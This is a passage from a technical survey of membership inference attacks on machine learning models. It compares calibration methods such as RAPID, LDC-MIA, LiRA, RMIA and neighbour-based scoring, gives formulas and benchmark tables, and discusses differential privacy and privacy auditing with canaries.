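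Watson and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models with several values of ε. At ε = 100 and ε = 1,000, the calibrated loss could identify some members with high precision. As ε approached 1, both the raw and the calibrated attack became no better than guessing. Watson and colleagues also looked at the images the attack identified with over 90% precision at ε = 1,000 but missed at ε = 10 or below. Many were unusual for their class, but they did not seem to be extreme outliers, and there was no other obvious pattern.

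Even a small amount of noise can greatly weaken an attack. When He and colleagues added only enough noise to give an ε above 5,000, the TPR of their RAPID attack at 0.1% FPR fell from 3.0% to 0.2%. The target model's accuracy also fell, from 77.1% to 66.8%, so part of the protection may come from the model having learned less.

### Making the target forget

Training reference models from scratch takes a lot of compute if the target is large. Watson and colleagues suggest a method that takes less compute for attackers who have the target's parameters: they copy the target, continue training the copy on new data from the same distribution, and use it as the reference model. Neural networks tend to forget earlier training examples when they train on new ones, especially examples with unusual features. The copy's loss on such members rises again, and the difference between its loss and the target's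 shows which examples it has forgotten.

The copy needs fewer passes through the data than a new model, but it is usually a worse reference. On CIFAR-10, the loss score had an AUC of 0.708 with the copy, 0.676 without calibration and 0.731 with a reference model trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, the AUC with the copy was 0.886, lower than with either alternative. This is probably because the copy has memorized some members and still acts partly as an IN model, so subtracting its score removes some of the membership effect.

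If the target model was fine-tuned (trained further on new data), an earlier version trained without the new examples may already be available. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this earlier version as the reference for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It reports near-perfect detection of the fine-tuning images, even without their captions. The attacker must be able to get the earlier version, and the method cannot detect the data used to train that version.

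### Non-members that calibration moves up

Subtraction can also create false positives that the raw score would have avoided. Suppose the target has a loss of 1.5 on a non-member and the reference models have an average loss of 4, which gives a calibrated score of 2.5. A member with a target loss of 0.01 and an average reference loss of 1 scores only 0.99, so the calibrated attack ranks the non-member higher. But the target classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so its loss of 1.5 on the non-member is good evidence that it didn't train on that image.

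He and colleagues found that calibration increased the overlap between members and non-members for losses between 0.002 and 1, as well as for losses above 1.

They attribute these errors partly to the noise that reference models add, and partly to the reference data, which is only a sample. If an image resembles many pictures in the target's training data but few in the reference data, the reference models overestimate its difficulty.

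### Using the raw and calibrated scores together

RAPID, He and colleagues' remedy, uses a small neural network to combine the raw and calibrated scores. To train it, the attacker needs a stand-in for the target, trained on similar data, and a few reference models. The attacker knows which examples are members of the stand-in's training set, and computes both scores for members and non-members. The network learns to predict membership from these scores, and the attacker then applies it to the target's scores. If it works as intended, the network learns that a high calibrated score is weak evidence of membership when the target's loss is also high.

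In the main experiments, He and colleagues used four reference models and averaged every model's output over eight altered copies of each image. Their version of Watson and colleagues' attack also used four reference models. The table shows the results for VGG16 classifiers on three data sets: CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 (a larger relative of CIFAR-10) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

| Data set | Score | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Balanced accuracy |
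|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Raw loss | 0.1% | 83.4% |
| | Calibrated loss | 2.0% | 68.9% |
| | RAPID | 18.8% | 89.1% |
| CINIC-10 | Raw loss | 0.1% | 65.8% |
| | Calibrated loss | 1.3% | 58.9% |
| | RAPID | 4.9% | 70.5% |
| SVHN | Raw loss | 0.1% | 55.8% |
| | Calibrated loss | 1.2% | 53.4% |
| | RAPID | 2.9% | 57.1% |

Calibration alone improved the TPR but reduced accuracy every time, while RAPID improved both. To check how much of this came from the raw score, He and colleagues ran a version on CINIC-10 without the altered copies. Adding the raw loss to the calibrated loss raised accuracy from 59.6% to 66.6% and the AUC from 0.658 to 0.739. Calibrated scores based on the gradient norm and on confidence also improved.

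They got a similar result with LiRA, which uses the spread of the reference scores as well as their average. Adding the raw score to a version of LiRA with 128 reference models raised its TPR at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 4.5%, and its balanced accuracy from 57.5% to 68.7%. So even a calibration that takes much more computation leaves out useful information about high-loss non-members. RAPID took 0.58 hours on one graphics card, the simple calibrated attack 0.46 hours and this version of LiRA 13.8 hours.

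RAPID depends on the stand-in model behaving like the target model. When He and colleagues trained the attacker's models on images from a different source, the TPR at 0.1% FPR dropped noticeably. Using a different network architecture usually lowered it less, except with MobileNetV2, which has an unusual design.

The evidence for text is weaker. He and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. RAPID raised the AUC from 0.654 to 0.745 for the smaller version of BERT and to 0.700 for the larger one. At 0.1% FPR, it found 1.1% of members instead of 0.4% for the smaller version. For the larger version, it found 0.2% with or without the raw score. These TPRs are very uncertain because the test had only 968 non-members, so the threshold depends on about one of them. He and colleagues suggest that there was less to correct because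 a pretrained model already has a low loss on most non-members.

### Adding class labels and neighbours

LDC-MIA, the attack in *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks*, also trains a small network on a stand-in's members and non-members. It uses one stand-in and one reference model. The network receives the example's class label as well as the raw and calibrated scores, because the best threshold differs between classes. In the paper's CIFAR-10 example, a threshold that identifies members with high precision among aeroplanes produces many more false positives among cats and deer.

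LDC-MIA also adjusts the calibrated score for how common similar examples are:

adjusted score = (target's score − reference's score) / number of neighbours

Two examples in the attacker's data are neighbours if the reference model's outputs for them, taken from the last layer before the softmax, have a cosine similarity above zero. The attacker divides by the number of neighbours because a non-member may have a low loss when the target trained on many examples like it. The division lowers the scores of such non-members.

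This adjustment is meant to remove false positives that have more neighbours in the target's training data than in the reference data. But the attacker cannot see the target's data, so the count only shows whether an example is common in general. On CIFAR-10, the paper finds that the adjustment improves the score, but only at false positive rates below 0.01%. With 12,500 non-members, those rates allow at most one false positive, which is too few to establish whether the adjustment helps.

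The evidence for the complete attack is stronger. The table compares it with the raw loss and with Watson and colleagues' calibrated loss, using averages over five runs.

| Target | TPR at 0.1% FPR: raw / calibrated / LDC-MIA | Balanced accuracy: raw / calibrated / LDC-MIA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.0% / 1.0% / 2.3% | 68.8% / 66.2% / 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.0% / 0.4% / 1.6% | 69.8% / 66.2% / 67.8% |
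| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.0% / 0.9% / 4.2% | 82.9% / 71.1% / 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 0.2% / 1.1% / 3.8% | 84.8% / 73.8% / 85.1% |
| CINIC-10, VGG16 | 0.0% / 0.4% / 1.6% | 77.1% / 71.8% / 75.7% |
| Adult | 0.0% / 0.4% / 1.2% | 55.1% / 54.9% / 56.3% |
| German Credit | 0.5% / 1.5% / 2.5% | 60.3% / 59.3% / 59.5% |

LDC-MIA had a higher TPR and accuracy than the calibrated loss for every target, but it was not always as accurate as the raw loss. The German Credit figures need the same caution as the BERT figures, because with 200 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows no false positives.

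Removing any one input from a CIFAR-10 attack weakened it, and removing the calibrated score weakened it most. Removing the raw score lowered the TPR at every FPR, while removing the class label lowered it mainly at low FPRs.

Training the models for LDC-MIA took 39 minutes on CIFAR-10, about twice as long as for the calibrated loss. Its TPR at 1% FPR stayed near 9% whether it used 2 extra models or 256. LiRA's TPR was lower with up to 16 models, at 7.1%, but rose to 15.8% with 32 and 21.3% with 256. LDC-MIA therefore suits an attacker who can train only a few models.

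### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A newer comparison supports He and colleagues' argument for using the raw score. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) tests a version of RAPID on 12 combinations of data set and model, with 64 reference models. This version uses BASE's score as the calibrated score, so comparing the two shows what the raw loss adds. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, adding the raw loss raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 8.2% to 11.5%. On most of the 12 combinations, RAPID did better than both BASE and a version of LiRA that uses only OUT models.

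RAPID had the highest AUC on 8 of the 12 combinations. At 0.1% FPR, it came first on six, and the paper's own attack, BaVarIA-n, came first on the other six. The raw loss seems to improve the overall ranking more than the ranking of the few highest-scoring examples, which fits the idea that it mainly corrects the scores of high-loss non-members.

Xu and Tan (2025), in *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models*, also replace a fixed formula with a small neural network. Its inputs are the target's loss and the average and standard deviation of the reference models' losses. They train the reference models to imitate the target's outputs on other data, so the attacker doesn't need correct labels. They report better results than existing attacks on three image data sets and four architectures.

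They argue that LiRA misses members with low "self-influence", meaning members that had little effect on the target, and support this by showing that LiRA's score rises with self-influence. But they define self-influence as the target's score minus the average score of reference models, using a rescaled version of the probability for the correct label. This is effectively a calibrated score, and LiRA's score increases with it when the spread is the same for every example. The correlation therefore follows mostly from the definition. Their finding that the neural network's scores show no such clear trend is more informative. It suggests that the network can rank some members highly even though the target and the reference models treat them almost alike.

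## Using the spread of reference scores

Subtracting the reference models' average treats gaps of the same size alike. Suppose the target model scores two photographs exactly 1.0 above the average of models that did not train on them. For the first photograph, the reference scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the scores are normally distributed, a model that did not train on the photograph would score this high only about 0.04% of the time. For the second photograph, the standard deviation is 1.0, and such a model would score this high about 16% of the time. Both photographs get a calibrated score of 1.0, even though the first gap is strong evidence of membership and the second is weak evidence.

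LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, accounts for this spread by fitting a distribution to each example's reference scores. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes LiRA as the main benchmark for newer attacks.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

LiRA is based on the same likelihood ratio that Sablayrolles and colleagues used, which measures how much more probable the target model is if the example is a member than if it is not.

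By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the test that thresholds this ratio has the highest TPR of all tests with the same FPR. Each outcome that the attacker counts as "member" adds its probability under non-membership to the FPR and its probability under membership to the TPR. Suppose outcome A has a probability of 0.1% for non-members and 2% for members, while outcome B has probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%. If the FPR can be at most 0.1%, the attacker should choose A. In general, the attacker should start with the outcomes that have the highest ratio and stop when the FPR reaches its limit.

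Nobody can compute the exact ratio for a neural network, because there are too many possible models. LiRA replaces the model with a single number, the model's score on the example. It then assumes that this score is normally distributed and estimates the distribution from a limited number of reference models. The lemma's guarantee applies only to the exact ratio, so another attack could in principle perform better than LiRA.

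Researchers usually test LiRA with one threshold for all examples. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) points out that this controls the FPR only over the whole population. Some non-members can be much more likely than others to cause a false positive.

### LiRA step by step

The full version of LiRA has four steps:

1. The attacker trains reference models on random halves of a data pool, chosen so that each example is in the training data of exactly half the models. Every example then has equal numbers of IN and OUT models.
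2. For each model, the attacker takes the probability p of the correct label and converts it to log odds, φ = log(p / (1 − p)). Carlini and colleagues call this logit scaling.
3. For each example, the attacker computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the IN models' log odds, and does the same for the OUT models.
4. The attacker computes the target's log odds on the example and divides the IN distribution's density at that value by the OUT distribution's density.

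The logarithm of the result is

log likelihood ratio = (φ − μ_out)² / (2σ_out²) − (φ − μ_in)² / (2σ_in²) + log(σ_out / σ_in)

Suppose the OUT models have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the IN models have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. If the target's log odds are 4.5, the log likelihood ratio is 3.15, so the observed value is about 23 times as likely if the example is a member as if it is not.

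Logit scaling matters because probabilities and losses don't look normally distributed. Probabilities bunch up near 0 or 1, and losses near 0. Log odds have no upper or lower limit and spread out the most confident predictions. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 correspond to losses of 0.01 and 0.0001, but to log odds of 4.6 and 9.2. When Carlini and colleagues tried several such statistics, the AUC was always between 0.68 and 0.72, while the TPR at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude.

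Rounding can make the calculation inaccurate when p is very close to 1. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by replacing 1 − p with the sum of the probabilities of all the other classes, which requires access to the model's full output. If the attacker can see the logits, subtracting the largest incorrect logit from the correct one works about as well.

This full version is called online LiRA, because the attacker has to train IN models after learning which examples to test. Offline LiRA uses only OUT models, which the attacker can train in advance. It computes the probability that an OUT model would score at least as high as the target. In the example above, the target is 2.5 standard deviations above the OUT mean, so this probability is about 0.6%. The attacker calls the example a member if the probability is below the desired FPR, as *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under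 Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes.

The offline test can wrongly suggest membership when a score is too high for a typical non-member but too low for a member. Suppose the OUT models have a mean of 0, the IN models have a mean of 8, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A target score of 2.5 again has an offline probability of 0.6%, which suggests membership. But a member would almost certainly score much higher, and the likelihood ratio is only about 6 in a million. Subtracting the OUT average causes the same problem with high-loss non-members.

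### What each part of LiRA adds

Carlini and colleagues built both versions up from the loss attack on CIFAR-10 and measured the TPR at 0.1% FPR after each addition.

| Attack | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| + a separate threshold for each example | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| + logit scaling | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| + Gaussian fit | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| + repeated queries | 7.1% | 8.4% |

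In the second row, the offline attack subtracts the OUT average, as Watson and colleagues do. The online attack subtracts the midpoint between the IN and OUT averages, following Sablayrolles and colleagues.

In the offline attack, logit scaling gave the largest improvement. The Gaussian fit, which uses differences in spread, added nothing, although these differences can matter a great deal in principle. Logit scaling is useful only with per-example thresholds. On the raw loss alone, it raised the TPR only from 0.0% to 0.1%.

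Online, the Gaussian fit nearly tripled the TPR. If the IN and OUT models have the same spread σ, the log likelihood ratio simplifies to

(μ_in − μ_out) / σ² × (φ − midpoint of μ_in and μ_out)

Subtracting the midpoint gives only the last factor. The Gaussian fit also multiplies by the gap between the two means, so it gives more weight to examples on which training has a large effect. This gap probably accounts for more of the improvement than the spread does. With 1,024 reference models, replacing each example's own variances with ones shared by all examples lowered the TPR only from 8.4% to 7.9%.

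Querying the model on several flipped and shifted copies of an image helps because developers often train image classifiers on such copies, and the model may have memorised them too. Querying the original and its mirror image raised the online TPR from 5.6% to 7.5%. Querying 18 copies raised it to 8.4%, and querying all 162 possible copies raised it no further.

Balanced accuracy gives a much less dramatic picture of the same attacks. In this comparison, Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models:

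| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Loss minus OUT average | 1.3% | 59.1% | 5.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss minus IN/OUT midpoint | 1.7% | 56.3% | 7.4% | 69.1% |
| Online LiRA | 8.4% | 63.8% | 27.6% | 82.6% |

LiRA is only 4 or 5 points more accurate than the raw loss, but it finds many members at a threshold where the raw loss finds almost none. Unlike simple subtraction, it doesn't reduce accuracy. LiRA's advantage was much smaller on a GPT-2 language model, where its TPR was 1.4% and subtracting the OUT average gave 1.1%.

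### The number of reference models

Training a CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 model took Carlini and colleagues six minutes, so training 256 in sequence would take about 26 hours. They used only 64 models for ImageNet. The attacker can use the same models to test every example in the pool, so auditing a whole data set takes far less computation per example than testing one person's record. But an online attacker who later receives a new candidate has to train more models, because none of the existing ones was trained on it.

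On CIFAR-10, LiRA had diminishing returns beyond 64 models. With fewer than 64, its performance fell quickly because it had too few scores to estimate each example's variance. With eight models, each variance comes from only four scores, and an estimate that is too small by chance can make an ordinary score look extreme. Carlini and colleagues got better results with few models by sharing variances across examples while estimating the means separately.

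"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" reports that offline LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR was at most 20% lower, in relative terms, than online LiRA's with the same number of models, but later tests found a much larger difference.

### Mismatched data and training methods

An attacker rarely has the target model's training data or knows exactly how the developer trained the model. In the main experiments, the reference models' training data overlapped with the target's. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this overlap mattered by training a target and 128 OUT reference models on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with similar images from ImageNet. The attack worked equally well when the reference models shared no training images with the target.

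When the target had trained on the CIFAR-10 images and the reference models on the ImageNet images, the attack's TPR at low FPRs fell, but its AUC was much higher. Carlini and colleagues could not explain this.

They also varied the target's architecture, optimizer (the algorithm that updates the model's parameters) and data augmentation (the altered copies used in training), using 64 reference models with shared variances. The attack was strongest when the attacker guessed these choices correctly, but a similar architecture worked almost as well as the same one, and the optimizer hardly mattered. A wrong guess about augmentation weakened the attack most. The attacker uses this guess both to train the reference models and to choose the altered copies for repeated queries.

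The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 classifiers that others had trained and published. Against a ResNet-34, using ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 reference models lowered the TPR at 0.1% FPR from about 5% to 4%.

### Counting reference scores instead of fitting a curve

Ye and colleagues use the spread without assuming that the losses follow a normal distribution. Their attack collects the losses of many OUT models on an example and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of those losses. For an FPR of 5%, only 5% of the losses fall below the threshold. The attacker can therefore choose the FPR in advance, separately for each example.

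The drawback is that N OUT models cannot support an FPR below 1/N. With 100 models, the strictest threshold is the lowest of the 100 losses, which corresponds to an FPR of about 1%. If the target's loss is lower than all of them, the attacker cannot tell whether such a loss would occur in 1% of OUT models or in 0.01%. Even 256 models are too few for an FPR of 0.1%. Ye and colleagues trained 999 reference models for some of their tests and used interpolation to estimate thresholds for even lower rates.

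On a classifier of shopping records, their attack found 20.4% of members at about 5% FPR, while attacks that ignored each example's difficulty found 6.6%. An idealised attacker who knew all the other training examples and trained reference models on exactly those found 81.6%. Much of the spread in ordinary reference scores therefore comes from not knowing which other examples the target trained on, and more reference models cannot remove that uncertainty.

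LiRA avoids the 1/N limit by extrapolating from the fitted normal curve, but the extrapolation may be wrong. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* tested whether log odds are normally distributed for each example. The test, which would reject 5% of truly normal distributions, rejected about 6% for one CIFAR-10 classifier. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, it rejected 74% of the IN distributions and 11% of the OUT distributions. The normal distribution still gave better attacks than the three alternatives the paper tried, so a LiRA score can rank examples well even when the probability it implies is inaccurate.

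With 29 reference models on CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues' attack had a higher AUC than LiRA and a similar TPR at low FPRs. They tested only one target model.

### RMIA

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) designed an attack for people who can train only a few reference models. Their paper, *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, calls it RMIA, for robust membership inference attack. It compares the candidate x with many other examples z from the same population, and asks whether the target model is more probable if x was in its training data or if z was there instead. Applying Bayes' rule turns this into a comparison of two ratios:

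ratio(x) = target's probability for x / average probability for x over the reference models

RMIA score(x) = share of population examples z for which ratio(x) / ratio(z) ≥ γ

An example's probability here is the probability a model assigns to its correct label. The parameter γ is the factor by which ratio(x) must exceed ratio(z). Suppose the target gives x a probability of 0.95 and the reference models give it 0.50 on average, so ratio(x) is 1.9. If four population images have ratios of 0.8, 1.02, 1.4 and 1.5, ratio(x) exceeds all four at γ = 1, and x scores 1. At γ = 2, which Zarifzadeh and colleagues used, ratio(x) is large enough relative to only the first, and x scores 0.25.

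At γ = 1, the score is the percentile of ratio(x) in the population. This makes it easy to choose a threshold, since 0.999 should give an FPR of about 0.1%. If the attacker uses the same population for every candidate, the score never falls as ratio(x) rises, so ranking candidates by RMIA score is the same as ranking them by ratio(x), apart from ties. This is a reason to doubt Zarifzadeh and colleagues' claim that comparing with the population also makes the attack more powerful. The logarithm of ratio(x) is the BASE score, which is why Lassila and colleagues could prove that BASE and RMIA have the same ROC curve at γ = 1.

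Using too few population examples weakens the attack, probably by creating ties. On CIFAR-10 with 254 reference models, the AUC rose from 0.587 with 25 population images to 0.683 with 2,500 and 0.692 with 25,000.

### The offline correction

The average in ratio(x) should include equal numbers of IN and OUT models. An offline attacker has only OUT models, so Zarifzadeh and colleagues estimate what the IN models would have given. They assume a straight-line relationship in which an example that OUT models predict with probability 1 also gets probability 1 from IN models:

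IN average ≈ a × OUT average + (1 − a)

Averaging the two gives the denominator of ratio(x):

corrected average = ½ × [(1 + a) × OUT average + (1 − a)]

The attacker chooses a by running the attack on one of the reference models, whose members are known. Zarifzadeh and colleagues used a = 0.3 for CIFAR-10. At a = 1, the formula leaves the OUT average unchanged.

The correction matters most for difficult examples. Suppose the OUT models give the correct label of a non-member an average probability of 0.01, and the target happens to give it 0.2. The uncorrected ratio is 20, far above the earlier candidate's 1.9. But a probability of 0.2 would be low for an image the target had trained on. With a = 0.3, the corrected average is 0.36 and the ratio falls to 0.56, so the non-member now correctly ranks below the other candidate, whose corrected ratio is 1.41. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the correction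 lowered the AUC by up to 5.5 points.

This may also explain why RMIA works well on unusual non-members. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models using images from CINIC-10 as non-members. RMIA's AUC was at least 21% higher than that of Ye and colleagues' attack, and offline LiRA was little better than guessing. With random noise as non-members, offline LiRA was worse than guessing.

### Results with one to four reference models

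Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of reference models. Each cell gives the AUC and the TPR at 0.01% FPR, averaged over ten target models.

| Reference models | Ye and colleagues | Offline LiRA | Online LiRA | Offline RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.637 / 0.07% | 0.532 / 0.48% | Not possible | 0.686 / 1.19% |
| 2 | 0.634 / 0.32% | 0.544 / 0.67% | 0.640 / 0.76% | 0.701 / 1.71% |
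| 4 | 0.635 / 0.65% | 0.546 / 0.97% | 0.670 / 1.38% | 0.710 / 2.91% |
| 127 (254 for online LiRA) | 0.644 / 1.52% | 0.552 / 1.37% | 0.720 / 3.39% | 0.717 / 4.18% |

Online LiRA needs at least one IN and one OUT model. RMIA's AUC was already close to its best with one reference model, but its TPR more than tripled when the number of models rose from one to 127. RMIA also led on CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and ImageNet with one, two or four models. However, its TPR on ImageNet at 0.01% FPR was only 0.06% with one model and 0.45% with four.

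RMIA and LiRA queried the target with 18 copies of each image, while Ye and colleagues' attack used only the original. With 127 models and one query per image, RMIA had a TPR of 2.4% and Ye and colleagues' attack had 1.5%, so the extra queries explain only part of RMIA's lead.

Offline LiRA did much worse than online LiRA, with an AUC of 0.552 compared with 0.720 in the last row. Zarifzadeh and colleagues used Carlini and colleagues' code, and they cite two earlier papers, one also co-written by Shokri, that found weaker offline results than the original LiRA paper reported.

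When the target model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the reference models on CINIC-10, every attack became weaker. RMIA still performed best, with an AUC up to 25% higher than LiRA's with two reference models. An attacker could therefore make some use of existing models trained on similar data instead of training new ones.

### Which attack to use with how many models

Newer comparisons contradict Zarifzadeh and colleagues' results for attacks with many reference models. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tested classifiers adapted from pretrained models, with either 16 or 1,024 training examples per class. LiRA improved considerably as the number of reference models grew and levelled off at about 64. RMIA was less sensitive to the number of models but never did better than LiRA.

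*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* explains this trade-off by ordering the attacks by how many quantities they estimate for each example. RMIA at γ = 1 estimates one average, while LiRA estimates two means and two variances. The paper also tests two attacks in between. This table gives the paper's results as TPR at 1% FPR, averaged over 12 combinations of data set and model, using both IN and OUT models.

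| Estimated for each example | 8 models | 64 models | 254 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average (RMIA) | 15.7% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| IN and OUT means | 19.4% | 23.9% | 24.5% |
| IN and OUT means, one variance | 16.0% | 26.5% | 27.7% |
| IN and OUT means, IN and OUT variances | 7.1% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| LiRA, with shared variances below 64 models | 20.6% | 26.6% | 28.3% |

With 254 models, using separate IN and OUT means added 4.8 points to RMIA's TPR. Estimating a variance for each example added another 3.2, and distinguishing the IN and OUT variances added 0.6. The spread therefore helps, but less than knowing how much training on an example changes its score. With eight models, the variance estimates were so poor that using them made the attack worse.

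The paper recommends RMIA for small numbers of models and LiRA for large ones, with the change at about 32 to 64. But the recommendation of RMIA is based on a comparison with the version of LiRA that always estimates separate variances. The released version of LiRA shares variances when there are few models, and with eight models it beat RMIA on 8 of the 12 combinations and tied on one. RMIA's clearest advantage is therefore with one to four OUT models, and the evidence for that comes from RMIA's designers.

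With 64 or more models, LiRA is the better choice in both newer comparisons, but Zarifzadeh and colleagues found RMIA slightly ahead of online LiRA on CIFAR-10 even with 254 models. They measured TPR at 0.01% FPR and used γ = 2, which may account for some of the disagreement. A stricter FPR alone does not seem to explain it, because *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* also reports that the more detailed attacks did better at 0.1% FPR.

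The paper's own attack, BaVarIA-n, replaces LiRA's abrupt switch between shared and separate variances with a gradual one. If an example has n scores in a group, its variance estimate is roughly

(2 × shared variance + n × the example's own variance) / (n + 2)

This leaves out a term for how far the example's average lies from the overall average. With four scores, the shared variance has a third of the weight, and with 127 it has under 2%. At 64 models, BaVarIA-n beat online LiRA on all 12 combinations, but always by less than one percentage point. In the offline setting, it beat offline LiRA on 10 of the 12, by up to 8.3 points, and raised the average TPR from 21.6% to 24.6%. It does better offline because it estimates how a member would score from general information about IN models, which offline LiRA does not use.

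None of these attacks worked well against strong differential privacy. On four models trained with ε between 5.7 and 8.9, LiRA, BaVarIA-n and RMIA had TPRs between 0.9% and 1.5% at 1% FPR, where guessing would give 1%. RMIA was the best on all four, but by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Some researchers are trying to get similar information with less training. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes work by Galichin and colleagues, who train reference models to imitate the target. They report better results than LiRA on images, but training the models still takes most of the computation. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* describes BMIA, an attack that uses the target's own parameters instead of scores from many reference models. It approximates the range of parameter values that training could plausibly have produced, then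 uses that range to estimate how much an example's score would vary.

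## Estimating difficulty from similar examples

Training even one reference model can take too much compute when the target is large, and an attacker may have no suitable data to train it on. The attacker can instead estimate an example's difficulty with less compute by checking how the target model scores similar examples outside its training data. Rescaling the target's outputs with a temperature also avoids the need for reference models.

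### Comparing a text with altered copies

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, replace single words in a text to produce "neighbours", and use the neighbours' average loss as the text's difficulty:

calibrated score = average loss on the neighbours − loss on the text

Both losses come from the target model. If its loss is 3.0 on a text and averages 3.4 on the neighbours, the score is 0.4.

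The method assumes that changing a text slightly, while preserving its meaning and grammar, leaves it about as probable as before under any reasonable model of the language. The neighbours must also be non-members. Their average loss then approximates the loss the text would have had if the model had not trained on it.

The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. If replacing a word raised the loss of every text by 0.2, the ranking would stay the same. Errors arise when the increase varies between texts. Almost any substitution makes a proverb much less probable, for example, so a non-member that quotes one could get a high score.

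Mattern and colleagues use BERT to suggest replacement words. They leave the original word in place but randomly blank out about 70% of the numbers that represent it, because BERT might turn "The movie was great" into "The movie was bad" if they hid the word completely. They keep the 100 most suitable neighbours, each with one word changed.

They tested the attack on small GPT-2 models fine-tuned on news summaries, tweets and Wikipedia text, and compared it with attacks that use one reference model. The table shows each attack's true positive rate (TPR) at a 0.1% false positive rate (FPR).

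| Source of the difficulty estimate | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw loss) | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Neighbours | 1.73% | 1.43% | 0.27% |
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 0.91% | 0.98% | 0.12% |
| Reference model trained on related data (better of two) | 0.95% | 1.19% | Not tested |
| Reference model trained on data from the same source | 3.76% | 1.59% | 3.70% |

Neighbours worked better than every reference model except the one trained on data from the same source, which few attackers could obtain. On Wikipedia, that reference model had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for neighbours. On tweets, one of the reference models trained on related data also had a higher AUC than neighbours (0.81 compared with 0.77), although it found fewer members at strict thresholds.

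Using more neighbours raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR on news from 0.53% with five to 1.73% with 100. Changing two words instead of one halved the TPR to 0.85%, probably because the altered texts were less comparable with the original. Differentially private training with ε = 10 reduced it to 0.13%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

### Neighbouring images in place of OUT models

Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, apply the same idea to images. They use the formula from offline LiRA, but fit the normal distribution to the target's own log odds on neighbouring images instead of the OUT models' log odds on the image itself:

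score = (target's log odds on the image − average over neighbours) / standard deviation over neighbours

Suppose the target's log odds are 6 on an image and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four neighbours. The neighbours average 2.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the image scores 3.1. Under the fitted normal distribution, a non-member would score this high about 0.1% of the time.

This requires a stronger smoothness assumption, because the spread of the scores now matters as well as their average. The standard deviation here measures how much the score varies between images under a single model, whereas in offline LiRA it measures how much one image's score varies between training runs, and the two need not be equal.

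A neighbour's distance from the image also matters. If the neighbour is too far away, its difficulty reveals little about the image's difficulty. If it is too close and the model has memorised the image, the neighbour gets a high score too, and subtracting that score removes part of the membership effect, just as subtracting an IN model's score would. The best distance depends on how strongly the model memorises the image, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. Close neighbours do no harm when training barely changes the image's score, but a strongly memorised image needs more distant ones.

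Rita and colleagues therefore use two methods that control the distance only roughly:

- **Retrieved neighbours** are the most similar images of the same class in the test set, which the target did not train on. An existing image model, CLIP, measures the similarity, averaged over 18 shifted and flipped versions of the images.
- **Generated neighbours** come from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It adds noise to the original image and then removes it, which produces a variation. Adding more noise produces a more distant neighbour.

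They also tried scoring the neighbours on an early checkpoint, a copy of the target model saved before training finished. At that stage the model has learned general patterns but memorised few individual images, so even close neighbours get scores typical of non-members. The score for the image itself still comes from the finished model.

### Results on mislabelled canaries

Rita and colleagues tested these attacks on 500 canaries, which are examples that an auditor randomly includes in the training data or leaves out. They gave every canary a wrong label so that models would memorise it more strongly. They used three data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of CINIC-10 without the CIFAR-10 images) and three kinds of training (undefended, differentially private, and with RelaxLoss, a defence with no formal guarantee). For each of the nine combinations, they trained 64 models and included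 each canary in half of them.

The baseline is the uncalibrated loss, which Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) use as their score in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* when they can see only the final model. The table shows the TPR at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Undefended | RelaxLoss | Differentially private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated loss | 23.4% | 1.1% | 0.65% |
| Retrieved neighbours | 78.9% | 20.2% | 0.53% |
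| Retrieved, early checkpoint | 81.1% | 21.0% | 0.71% |
| Generated neighbours | 82.6% | 20.0% | 1.97% |
| Generated, early checkpoint | 85.0% | 21.5% | 2.51% |
| Offline LiRA | 97.0% | 69.2% | 12.21% |

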